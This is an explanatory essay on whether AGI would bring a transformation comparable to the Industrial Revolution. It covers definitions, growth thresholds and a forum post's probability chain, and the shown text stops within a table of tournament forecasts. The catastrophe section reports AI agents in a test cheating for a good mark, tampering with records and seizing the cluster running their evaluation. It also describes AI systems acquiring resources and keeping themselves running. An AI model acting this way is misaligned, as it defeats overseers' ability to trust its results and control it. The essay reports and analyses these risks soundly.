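# Would artificial general intelligence bring a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution?

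## What do "AGI" and "transformative AI" mean, and how large was the Industrial Revolution?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks at comparable cost. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI describes what a technology can do and at what cost, while TAI describes its effect on the world, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research agenda by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024), makes the same distinction.

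The claim that AGI would be transformative is empirical, and it could turn out to be false. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in antiquity, but no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other necessary conditions were missing. His device was far weaker than eighteenth-century steam engines, so the parallel is loose, but it shows that a technology can exist without having the effects later associated with it.

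The size of that gap depends on the probability of TAI given AGI, written P(TAI | AGI). This conditional probability is the chance that AI proves transformative if somebody builds AGI, and it can be low even if AGI is nearly certain to arrive.

### How much must a machine do to count as AGI?

Definitions of AGI vary a good deal. Three of them, from weak to strong, cover most of the range:

| Version | Tasks the machine must be able to do | Standard it must reach | Does physical work count? |
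|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | A "significant fraction" of cognitive tasks | As well as any human, for no more money | No |
| Middle AGI | The vast majority of non-physical work, including complex projects lasting months | Expert level | No |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

The word "significant" makes the weak version vague. Someone who takes it to mean 30 percent of cognitive tasks is imagining a world where people still do the other 70 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out a further problem with any definition based on a share of tasks, which is that the set of tasks people do changes as machines take over some of them. Machines have probably already automated more than 80 percent of the work people did in 1800, and people found other work.

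The middle version comes from *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023, and the lowest, "Emerging", already included the chatbots of the day. On that scale a form of AGI has existed for years, and nobody would say it has brought an industrial revolution.

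Surveys of AI researchers use the term HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the answers of 352 machine-learning researchers, introduced the demanding wording in the table, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept it. Respondents set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also received the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces. The definition of HLMI could therefore be met even if hardly anyone used it. The essay *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

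*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier to achieve than doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, so readers will misinterpret a figure from one survey if they apply the other's definition.

Small changes of wording affect forecasts even within a single survey. The 2017 respondents also forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Yet in the mean forecast, full automation reached a 50 percent chance only after 122 years, much later than HLMI. If experts can be this inconsistent about two descriptions of nearly the same capability, their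 conditional forecasts about its effects deserve some caution too.

P(TAI | AGI) should be higher under a stronger definition of AGI, because a machine that does everything leaves fewer ways for the economy to go on as before. If one person puts the figure at 40 percent and another at 90, they may expect different effects from the same technology, or one may be thinking of weak AGI and the other of HLMI.

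### What counts as transformative?

The standard definition of TAI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Holden Karnofsky wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker (now Coefficient Giving) that was deciding whether to make AI risk a priority and wanted a term tied to impact. The rough version is the one already given, a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because that leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits any one of these descriptions:

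- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

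The second description concerns capability, so a machine that could do most jobs at human cost would count whether or not anyone employed it. Under the detailed definition, strong AGI is therefore transformative almost by stipulation, and P(TAI | AGI) is close to 1 for reasons unrelated to economics. Karnofsky recognized that neither definition strictly implies the other, and that AGI, having met the second description, would be likely "(though not definitely)" to meet the rough definition as well. The rough definition is the one to use because whether AGI would meet it is the open question.

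Karnofsky also meant TAI to be the more inclusive term, since AI could be transformative without being AGI. A system might read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while remaining hopeless at most other jobs. A leap in surveillance might conceivably do it too. In symbols:

P(TAI) = P(TAI | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(TAI | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

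The last term is greater than zero, so anyone who only multiplies a forecast for AGI by P(TAI | AGI) leaves out these narrower routes and underestimates the probability of TAI.

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, also at Open Philanthropy, found that most newcomers to the definition think it sets a lower bar than it does. He suspected this was partly due to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something on the scale of electrification or computing. Muehlhauser meant something far bigger, with a greater effect on measures of human welfare and power than the Scientific Revolution or either world war.

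Muehlhauser noted in a footnote that the transformative effect of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though most of it had yet to happen. Developments in AI might similarly guarantee a transformation decades before it appears in the statistics. If so, the absence of a boom in the first years after AGI would be only weak evidence against a later transformation.

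"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still not something anyone can measure, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complain about exactly that. They collected four published definitions of TAI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One spoke of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what would be radical; two leaned on the Industrial Revolution without saying what would be comparable to it. Their remedy was to split the concept. Every transformative change, on their account, is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. Beyond that, changes differ in breadth and in extremity, which gives three levels:

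- *Narrowly transformative* AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- *Transformative* AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity or the internal combustion engine did.
- *Radically transformative* AI also shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Only the radical level matches what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser mean by TAI. Distinguishing the levels is useful mainly because people who say that AI will "obviously" be transformative often have electricity in mind, which falls short of the radical level. Expert panels that rank AI against past technologies also have to choose which level they mean. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also note that no single technology has clearly produced a radical transformation by itself. The steam engine comes closest, but historians disagree about how much it mattered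 alone. AI may be an exception, since it is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology.

Ajeya Cotra instead defined transformative AI by a rate of economic growth. Cotra (2020) needed a target precise enough to forecast for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report that estimates when transformative AI will arrive by comparing the computing power of machines and brains. In a later interview, Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, Cotra explained that growth rose from roughly 0.1 percent a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1 percent after it, so an equally large event today would speed growth up tenfold again. Gross world product (GWP), the world's total economic output in a year, now grows by 2 to 3 percent annually. Ten times that is 20 to 30 percent, a rate at which the world economy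 would more than double every four years.

Cotra's definition requires software capable of causing that acceleration *if people use it everywhere it would be profitable*. Like Karnofsky's second description, this makes the definition of TAI depend more on capability. A system that regulators kept out of half the economy could meet Cotra's definition while growth stayed at 4 percent.

Writers still blur the two terms, describing transformative AI by its capabilities and AGI by its economic effects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, asked economists at a 2025 conference to assume that transformative AI exists. They described it as a very strong capability, a "country of geniuses in a data center", using a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. METR lists definitions of *AGI* that consist of economic effects,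 such as $100 billion in profits or world growth of 10 percent a year. If AGI is defined as 10 percent growth, then it raises growth by definition.

### How large was the Industrial Revolution?

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, and its annual growth rates were low by today's standards. The usual estimates put the growth of total British output below 1 percent a year in the middle of the eighteenth century, between 1.5 and 2 percent in the first decades of the nineteenth, and around 2 percent on average since. Because the population was growing fast, output per person rose much less than total output in the early decades.

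World figures moved later and started lower. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, an investigation from 2017, used estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong of world output per person, in 1990 international dollars. The figure hovered between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800. It then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. If we take 200 for the year 1800, annual growth per person works out at about 0.8 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century, 1.6 percent in the second half and 2.3 percent in the twentieth century. (These rates are already higher than Cotra's round 1 percent for total output after 1850. Nobody should lean hard on the second digit of any such number, or on the exact factor of ten.)

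The Industrial Revolution was enormous because growth continued, even though a rate of 0.8 percent would be considered weak today. Earlier societies had periods of growth that faded, which economic historians call efflorescences, but this time growth became self-sustaining. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the historian Joel Mokyr, who describes it as "a phase transition in economic history", after which the old parameters no longer hold. On DeLong's figures, average growth of about 1.8 percent a year between 1800 and 2000 multiplied income per person roughly 33 times.

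People living through the Industrial Revolution could easily have missed its scale. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill still doubted that machinery had lightened anyone's daily work, and that doubt became plainly wrong only after 1870.

Besides income, Muehlhauser's investigation covers life expectancy, extreme poverty, the energy each person captures from the environment, war-making capacity and the share of people who live in democracies. Muehlhauser used war-making capacity as a proxy for human welfare because historians have unusually good records of it, and because a society that can fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly passengers and medicine. All six measures bend sharply upward shortly after 1800. Average life expectancy stayed within a range of about 5 years throughout the pre-industrial period, but by 2000 it was some 36 years above its earlier peak. Before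 industrialization, nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty. Almost nobody lived in a democracy, with the share at 0.69 percent in 1800, the first year the dataset covers.

Other famous events had small effects compared with the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7 percent of the world's population, the conquests of Genghis Khan about 9.5 percent and the Second World War about 2.9 percent. None of them changed the long-run trends. The Second World War, for example, is a small kink in the curve of world population, after which the earlier trend resumes. Even a universal cure for cancer would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, about a thirteenth of the rise in world life expectancy since industrialisation.

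The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Muehlhauser concedes. There are no long-run data on happiness, trust or friendship, so the measures leave out much of what makes a life go well. The data on energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. The comparison omits the agricultural revolution because it predates written records. The Industrial Revolution also may not have caused all of these changes. Muehlhauser assumes it did for convenience, and calls the assumption "quite plausibly wrong". These weaknesses matter little here, because if changes of this size followed AI, few people would refuse to call it "transformative" over a dispute about causes.

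### How the choice of threshold alters the question

An economy that grows at rate *g* for *n* years multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to some candidate thresholds and shows how long an economy growing at 2 percent a year would need to reach the same multiple.

| Growth per year | Duration | Output multiplies by about | Time needed at 2 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
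| 2 percent | 20 years | 1.5 | 20 years |
| 10 percent | 10 years | 2.6 | 48 years |
| 18 percent | 20 years | 27 | 167 years |
| 20 percent | 20 years | 38 | 184 years |
| 30 percent | 20 years | 190 | 265 years |

At 20 percent annual growth, output would multiply over twenty years by a little more than world income per person did between 1800 and 2000. If population stayed roughly level, income per person would rise about as much in two decades as it did in those two centuries. That makes 20 percent growth, if anything, a demanding standard for matching the Industrial Revolution, which took about ten times as long.

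Duration matters as much as the rate. Two years of 20 percent growth would be an extraordinary boom, multiplying output by 1.44, but it might fade as earlier bursts of growth did. A sharp cut-off at 20 percent makes little sense, because 18 percent growth for 20 years would miss it and still make the world 27 times richer. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance to growth above 20 percent should add something for cases just below the cut-off when estimating the chance of a transformation.

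Ten percent growth for ten years is harder to classify. It would be extraordinary for the world as a whole, yet it amounts to about half a century of ordinary progress in a decade. Whether that is "comparable to the industrial revolution" depends on whether growth then stays high. Some economists would count it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the later version of the economists' agenda, gives their bar as productivity growth at least 3 to 5 times the historical average. If that average is about 2 percent, the bar is 6 to 10 percent, a fraction of Cotra's, though the 2024 draft had also listed 30 percent as a candidate threshold. Someone who thinks AGI would probably push growth to 8 percent and no further could therefore call it transformative by the economists' definition but not by Cotra's.

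Even the lower bar is far above recent experience. EIG's 2026 analysis *Understanding AI and productivity* considers a lasting rise in annual American productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. After a decade, output per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise. That gain would be substantial but, given the boom of 1995 to 2004, "hardly unprecedented".

Growth thresholds also miss some transformations. Under Karnofsky's third description, surveillance or weapons could remake civilisation without an economic boom, and a disaster that killed much of humanity would appear as negative growth. A full estimate of P(TAI | AGI) therefore needs more than a forecast of GWP. One forum post on AI timelines accounts for this by multiplying three probabilities: that AGI causes no global catastrophe, that it causes no extraordinary growth (meaning more than 20 percent a year for a couple of decades),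 and that it changes the world's trajectory in no other way.

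## How does the three-condition chain work, and what answer does it give?

The forum post dates from 2021. Its author, who said they had no special expertise, spent about 40 hours on a personal forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and needed a value for P(TAI | AGI) to make it. The post uses the weak definition of AGI and the rough definition of TAI.

The author came at the number from the other side, by estimating the chance that somebody builds AGI and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution follows. For that to happen, three conditions must all hold:

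- AGI causes no global catastrophe. The author gave this 90 percent.
- AGI causes no extraordinary rise in growth rates, given that there is no catastrophe: 70 percent.
- AGI causes no other, unforeseen change of trajectory, given that there is neither catastrophe nor extraordinary growth: 90 percent.

Multiplying 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9 gives a 56.7 percent chance that AGI is not transformative, so P(TAI | AGI) is 43.3 percent.

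In 1,000 possible worlds where somebody builds AGI, it causes a catastrophe in 100. Of the other 900, 30 percent, or 270, have extraordinary growth. In a tenth of the remaining 630, or 63, AGI changes the course of civilisation in some other way. The last 567 carry on much as before. So the 43.3 percent consists of 10 percentage points from catastrophe, 27 from growth and 6.3 from other changes.

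In general, let *c* be the chance of catastrophe given AGI, *g* the chance of extraordinary growth given AGI and no catastrophe, and *t* the chance of some other trajectory change given AGI and neither of the first two. Then:

P(TAI | AGI) = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *t*)

or, with the three routes written out separately:

P(TAI | AGI) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*g* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *g*)*t*

The three events don't have to be independent for the formula to work, because each probability is conditional on the earlier outcomes, though choosing numbers that respect those conditions is harder. The formula does require that the three routes cover everything anyone would call transformative and that every global catastrophe counts, with no threshold for how bad a "global catastrophe" has to be.

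The order of the conditions affects the split but not the total. A world that has ten years of explosive growth and then a disaster counts as a catastrophe, because catastrophe comes first in the chain. The 27 points cover only growth without a disaster, so the chance that AGI produces extraordinary growth at some point could be higher.

### Which of the three estimates matters most?

The table starts from the post's numbers and changes them.

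| Case | Catastrophe (*c*) | Growth (*g*) | Other change (*t*) | P(TAI given AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post's estimates | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43.3% |
| Growth much less likely | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| Growth twice as likely | 10% | 60% | 10% | 67.6% |
| Growth very likely | 10% | 88% | 10% | 90.3% |
| Catastrophe twice as likely | 20% | 30% | 10% | 49.6% |
| Other change twice as likely | 10% | 30% | 20% | 49.6% |
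| Other change as likely as not | 10% | 30% | 50% | 68.5% |
| All three slightly better than even | 54% | 54% | 54% | 90.3% |

Doubling the growth estimate adds about 24 points to the answer, while doubling either of the others adds about 6. This is partly because growth starts higher, at 30 percent. The gap is smaller for equal increases, since one extra point on growth adds 0.81 of a point to the total and one extra point on either of the others adds 0.63. Growth still matters most, because it already supplies 27 of the 43.3 points and people disagree about it most. Raising it from 0 to 100 percent, with the other two held at 10 percent, raises P(TAI | AGI) from 19 percent to 100 percent.

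The author thought most other people writing about AI timelines would put P(TAI | AGI) at around 90 percent, which requires the three "no" probabilities to multiply to 10 percent. With the post's estimates for catastrophe and other change, the growth estimate would have to be about 88 percent. If growth stayed at 30 percent, both of the other estimates would have to rise to about 62 percent, which few people would want to accept.

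The last row of the table shows that a person who thinks each route is only slightly more likely than not also ends up at 90 percent. By contrast, to put P(TAI | AGI) at 10 percent, someone who rates the three routes equally has to be about 96.5 percent sure that each one fails.

The 10 percent for other changes deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The author meant it to cover unforeseen changes, but some possible changes are foreseeable, such as a small group using AI to take lasting control of a country or the world. Raising it to 50 percent would change the answer as much as doubling the growth estimate does. The author later admitted not having thought much about the different ways powerful AI might be transformative.

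### How the 43 percent entered the forecast

The author made two forecasts of TAI and averaged them. One was an inside view, based on the author's own model of the case. The other was an outside view, which relies on similar past cases or other people's estimates. The author used P(TAI | AGI) only in the inside view.

There, the author gave 57 percent of the probability to worlds in which AGI (or something like it) isn't transformative, and treated TAI as impossible in those worlds. The other 43 percent went to worlds where it is possible, and in those the author forecast a date:

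- With 30 percent probability, neural networks will basically work. Here the author used a more conservative version of Cotra's method.
- With 70 percent probability they won't. Here the author relied on gut feeling, which gave TAI a 15 percent chance by 2050, 30 percent by 2080 and 50 percent by 2200.

The result was an inside-view chance of roughly 20 percent that TAI arrives by 2100. Dividing by 0.433 gives the author's implied chance of arrival by that date if TAI is possible, about 46 percent, so including the conditional probability more than halved the forecast.

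The three-condition chain limits the inside-view probability of transformative AI to 43 percent, however far ahead one looks, or to about 48 percent after the author's upward adjustment for bias. With either figure, there is no year by which transformative AI becomes more likely than not. Before the exercise, the author's gut feeling had put that year at around 2100.

The inside view treats "AGI does not imply TAI" as "TAI is impossible", which is a harsh simplification. Suppose somebody builds weak AGI in 2050, growth stays ordinary for forty years, and then a much better successor sets off a boom. The first machine wasn't transformative but its successor was, yet the inside view counts this as a world where transformative AI never arrives. The simplification also leaves little room for narrower systems that transform the world without being AGI. The author conceded this after readers asked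 why the forecast for AGI was higher than the one for TAI, and said a revised version would raise the TAI figures and lower the AGI figures by perhaps a few percentage points.

A fifth of the weight in the outside view went to Cotra's forecast, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Another fifth went to Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, and 30 percent to the author's adaptation of that method, limited to the class of past developments most similar to TAI. The remaining 30 percent was split equally among a 2016 survey of AI researchers, people who expected TAI soon, and one forecaster who expected it late.

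Davidson forecast when developers would build AGI, and the 2016 survey was about HLMI. Using these as forecasts of TAI in effect assumes that P(TAI | AGI) is 1, at least for the 30 percent of the weight they carry. The author explicitly corrected for this only once, by halving the late forecaster's probabilities as a guess at that person's doubts about the step from AGI to TAI.

In the final average the inside view got a weight of 20 percent and the outside view 80 percent. These are some of the results, with one forecast divided by the other in the last column:

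| Year | Chance of AGI by then | Chance of TAI by then | TAI as a share of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 5% | 71% |
| 2050 | 25% | 21% | 84% |
| 2100 | 43% | 37% | 86% |

The last column is a fair indication of the P(TAI | AGI) implied by the overall forecast, and it is about twice 43 percent. It isn't exact, because some time may pass between AGI and TAI and because TAI could come without AGI. If the whole forecast had used 43 percent, the chance of TAI by 2100 would have been about 19 percent instead of 37. Replacing the 43 percent with 100 percent would raise the inside view for 2100 from about 20 to about 46 percent, but this would add only 5 points to the overall figure because the inside view has a weight of one fifth.

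The author added a note saying that the 43 percent figure was closer to an inside view and "definitely not" an overall one, so quoting it as the author's considered opinion misreads the post.

Many forecasts don't state this probability, and the term "AI timelines" makes it easy to leave out. *AI forecasting*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term for when human-level AI will emerge. Toby Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* uses it for how long it will be before AI has transformative effects on the world. Those two dates coincide only if AGI is nearly certain to transform the world quickly. *My AI Opinions* instead treats the step from capability to use as a delay, the diffusion gap. A delay makes the forecast later but, unlike a probability below 1, doesn't allow for the possibility that the transformation never comes.

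### Where did the 30 percent for growth come from?

Much depends on the growth estimate, but the author said the three reasons for it weren't especially strong.

One was that automating things is hard. When a reader asked for more detail, the author mentioned having worked on an automated trading system and suspected that other people are a bit naive about automation. The author also cited a half-remembered argument from the economist Robin Hanson that automation has gone on at a steady pace for a long time.

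Another was a set of conversations with the economist Phil Trammell. The author came away from them with the impression that it is really hard for a new technology to produce growth rates above 20 percent a year, and that Trammell would put the chance of AGI doing so below 30 percent.

Finally, the author felt comfortable not deferring to the majority on this one number because he or she thought other people in the debate hadn't really taken these points in. This isn't a further reason to think growth unlikely.

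A commenter sharply objected that Hanson is an odd authority to cite for the view that full substitutes for human labour couldn't raise growth to 20 percent a year. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy run by emulations of human brains, Hanson argues that such substitutes would push annual growth above 400,000 percent.

The commenter also objected more generally that arguments about how hard automation is, and most of economists' usual arguments against rapid growth from AGI, extrapolate from a world in which nobody has built a substitute for human minds. They are reasons to think that AGI will come late or never. But P(TAI | AGI) assumes that AGI exists, so whatever made it hard to build has already been overcome. Lowering both P(AGI) and P(TAI | AGI) because automation is difficult counts the same difficulty twice.

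This seems right for strong AGI, and the author partly conceded in the original post that the difficulty of automation might be irrelevant if AGI means something like a human but better. It is much less convincing for weak AGI. If the machine does 30 percent of cognitive tasks, somebody still has to automate the other 70 percent, along with the physical work, and the difficulty of doing that directly affects how fast the economy grows afterwards. Whether the author's best argument is any good therefore depends on which definition of AGI is used.

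### How much of the disagreement is about words?

The strongest objection in the comments was to the 57 percent probability that AGI would not be transformative. One critic found that figure very hard to believe and thought even 10 percent would be a stretch. The critic argued that factories could produce huge quantities of intelligent labour, which could then improve and multiply the machinery that produces it. The critic also predicted that anyone who tried to describe the "AGI but no TAI" world in detail would run into contradictions or have to assume something very implausible.

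The author replied that the critic seemed to be picturing a better version of the human mind, while the post's definition of AGI falls well short of that on at least some reasonable readings. The author hadn't meant to choose an unusually weak definition and had based it partly on an even vaguer one found online. As the author understood it, the critic didn't think weak AGI strongly implied TAI either, but thought weak AGI was the wrong thing to analyse.

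Under the critic's definition, the author would assign a significantly higher probability to AGI being transformative. But the author wasn't ready to say that 90 percent was somewhat low, and didn't offer a new figure.

The critic's challenge to describe the world in detail is a good test of this explanation. With weak AGI the description is easy. Machines take over much of the routine writing, coding and analysis, people move into the work that is left, and growth rises from 2 percent to perhaps 4. That is coherent, and computers have already done something similar on a smaller scale. With HLMI the description also has to include some obstacle, such as governments that forbid most uses, or shortages of land, energy or capital that no amount of cheap labour can relieve. Such obstacles may well arise, but anyone who gives a low number has to argue for them.

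A stronger definition of AGI raises P(TAI | AGI) but makes AGI less likely by any given date. The author recognised this and said the AGI forecast would probably have to move later. As an invented example, suppose one person gives weak AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by some date and a 45 percent chance of proving transformative if it does, while another gives strong AGI 34 percent and 80 percent. Both would put the chance of a transformation at about 27 percent, despite disagreeing about both numbers.

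The bar for "transformative" also caused some confusion. When another commenter objected to the 20 percent cut-off, the author replied that it probably came from Cotra's report and that the growth route perhaps deserved a bit more probability to cover slightly slower booms. Raising the growth estimate from 30 to 40 percent would bring P(TAI | AGI) up to 51.4 percent. The author doubted that the cut-off was the main source of disagreement, unless the critics were counting something like 10 percent growth for ten years as transformative. In that case, most of the dispute would be about definitions.

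That commenter's second point is more substantive. AI systems might be used to gain control over the future before anyone uses them to expand the economy, or a war might destroy most of the economy while leaving such systems in control. On this view, the important moment is when the course of events becomes irreversible, and growth figures are a poor guide to that. This is an argument for a larger *t* in the chain, and it applies however one defines AGI.

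The author put P(TAI | AGI) at 43 percent and the critic put it at 90 or more, a gap of at least 47 points. Roughly half of that gap may come from different definitions of AGI. If the author had been thinking of strong AGI and had doubled the growth estimate to 60 percent, changing nothing else, P(TAI | AGI) would have been 67.6 percent. The 60 percent is only a guess at what "significantly larger" might mean, so the true share could easily be a third or three quarters.

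The remaining disagreement about the same machine is at least roughly 20 percentage points. If the other two estimates stay at 10 percent, the question is whether the chance that HLMI pushes growth above 20 percent a year for a couple of decades is closer to 60 percent or 88 percent.

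## How likely is AGI to cause a global catastrophe, and would that count as a transformation?

The three-condition chain begins with catastrophe. The rough definition of transformative AI (TAI) covers transitions for better or worse, though people who use the term usually have a boom in mind. If AI killed most of humanity, or permanently took control of the world from humans, the break in history would be at least as sharp as the one after 1800. Smaller disasters wouldn't meet this standard, so the answer depends heavily on how bad a disaster must be to count as a "global catastrophe".

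### How bad would it have to be?

The forum post that contains the chain, *My attempt to think about AI timelines*, leaves open whether a global catastrophe would count as a transformation. COVID-19 was a global catastrophe in the everyday sense, but it killed well under 1 percent of the world's population, and world output and life expectancy were close to their earlier paths within a few years. If somebody used AI to cause a disaster of that size, it would be horrible, but the world would probably look much the same a decade later.

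The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, used a much higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Even that might not be transformative, since the Black Death killed nearly as large a share of humanity without changing the long-run trends. At 1 percent growth a year, a population makes up a lost tenth in about eleven years. But a modern economy may be more fragile than a medieval one, and the AI that caused the disaster might still be around afterwards. Only some catastrophes just above this threshold would therefore be transformative.

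Permanent disempowerment means that people lose for good the ability to decide what happens in the world, whether many die or nobody does. It would be irreversible and affect everything, so it would easily be as large a transformation as the Industrial Revolution. So would extinction, which the tournament's organisers defined as a population below 5,000.

Lowering the bar for what counts as a catastrophe makes one more likely, but makes it less certain that a catastrophe would amount to TAI. AI specialists in the tournament thought the death of a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was between five and six times as likely. If *C* is the chance of a catastrophe above some bar, and *s* is the share of those catastrophes that change the course of civilisation, then the chain should use *C* × *s*. As a hypothetical example, a 30 percent chance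 of a COVID-sized disaster with *s* at 2 percent contributes 0.6 percentage points, while a 5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment with *s* at 100 percent contributes 5 points.

The chain in effect sets *s* at 100 percent. If the world recovered from half of the catastrophes included in the post's 10 percent estimate, that estimate would fall to 5 percent, and P(TAI | AGI) would fall from 43.3 to about 40.2 percent. This assumes that worlds that recover have the usual chances of extraordinary growth and other changes.

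### How might AGI cause a catastrophe?

People could lose control to AI systems that have goals of their own. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give an economic and a technological reason to expect this. The economic reason is competition. A firm or an army that keeps slow human decision-makers in the loop loses to one that doesn't, so each hands over a little more authority. The technological reason is that almost any goal gives a system cause to keep itself running and to acquire resources, which brings it into conflict with people over energy and raw materials. The system needn't be conscious or hostile for this to happen. (If people hand over authority voluntarily and no disaster follows, the case belongs under "other trajectory change".)

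People have already lost control of AI agents on a small scale. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exercise cheated to get a good mark, tampered with records, and eventually took over the cluster of computers running their own evaluation.

An AGI that obeys its users could still be misused by someone who wants to do harm. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on ways the arrival of AGI could go badly, suggests that lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle for biological weapons than for other weapons of mass destruction, since many potential attackers could get the materials and equipment. Cyber attacks are far more common, but to kill a tenth of humanity, one would have to knock out food, water or power in many countries for months.

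The remaining route to catastrophe is war. One team in the tournament worried that overconfident militaries would use AI in their strategic planning without understanding it and accidentally start a nuclear war. Another expected states to attack AGI systems, which might happen if a government thought a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Wars have many causes, though, so the chain should include only the risk that AGI adds. Superforecasters in the tournament already gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

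Most published estimates cover only the risk that humans lose control of AGI. Growiec and Prettner note that their analysis leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk should be higher.

### What do similar cases suggest?

Nobody can count how often superhuman AGI has caused disasters, because it has never existed. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, instead looked at things that resemble it in some way and counted how often they led to extinction. Forecasters call such a group of cases a reference class. The estimates assume that superhuman AGI exists, and the ones below give the chance of human extinction over fifty years:

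| Reference class | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that are far more capable than their neighbours | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

Freitas-Groff uses the species class to estimate the risk that people would fare alongside AGI as other animals have fared alongside people. About half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have driven nothing to extinction. Dividing that half by eight gives a risk of 6.25 percent, and dividing it by all 450 primate species gives about 0.1 percent.

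The extinction risk from a new invention is hard to estimate because no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical prior, a Beta distribution with both parameters set to one half. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes it is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting 7 such inventions gives 6.25 percent, while counting 80 gives 0.6 percent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which inventions one thinks would have looked threatening at the time.

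Across all the classes, the chance of extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff's overall figure varies by a factor of more than 100 depending on the type of average. It is about 4 percent with an ordinary average, which the highest estimates dominate, and about 0.03 percent with a geometric mean, which gives tiny estimates much more influence.

Extinction is also a narrower outcome than the chain requires. Freitas-Groff separately estimates that superhuman AGI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's resources, with means of 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff suggests that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, lies between the extinction and control figures. This inference is shaky because a share of resources isn't a probability. Governments and companies also control a large share of the world's resources, and few people would consider that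 a catastrophe.

Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the numbers as a starting point, and they are useful as one. Most of the reference classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%, but anyone who argues for a figure near zero has to explain why AGI is more like an asteroid than a new species.

### What do forecasters and specialists expect?

The persuasion tournament brought together 169 people. Some were superforecasters, who have measured records of unusually accurate forecasts, and the others were specialists in AI and other risks. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these median forecasts for disasters caused by AI:

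| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
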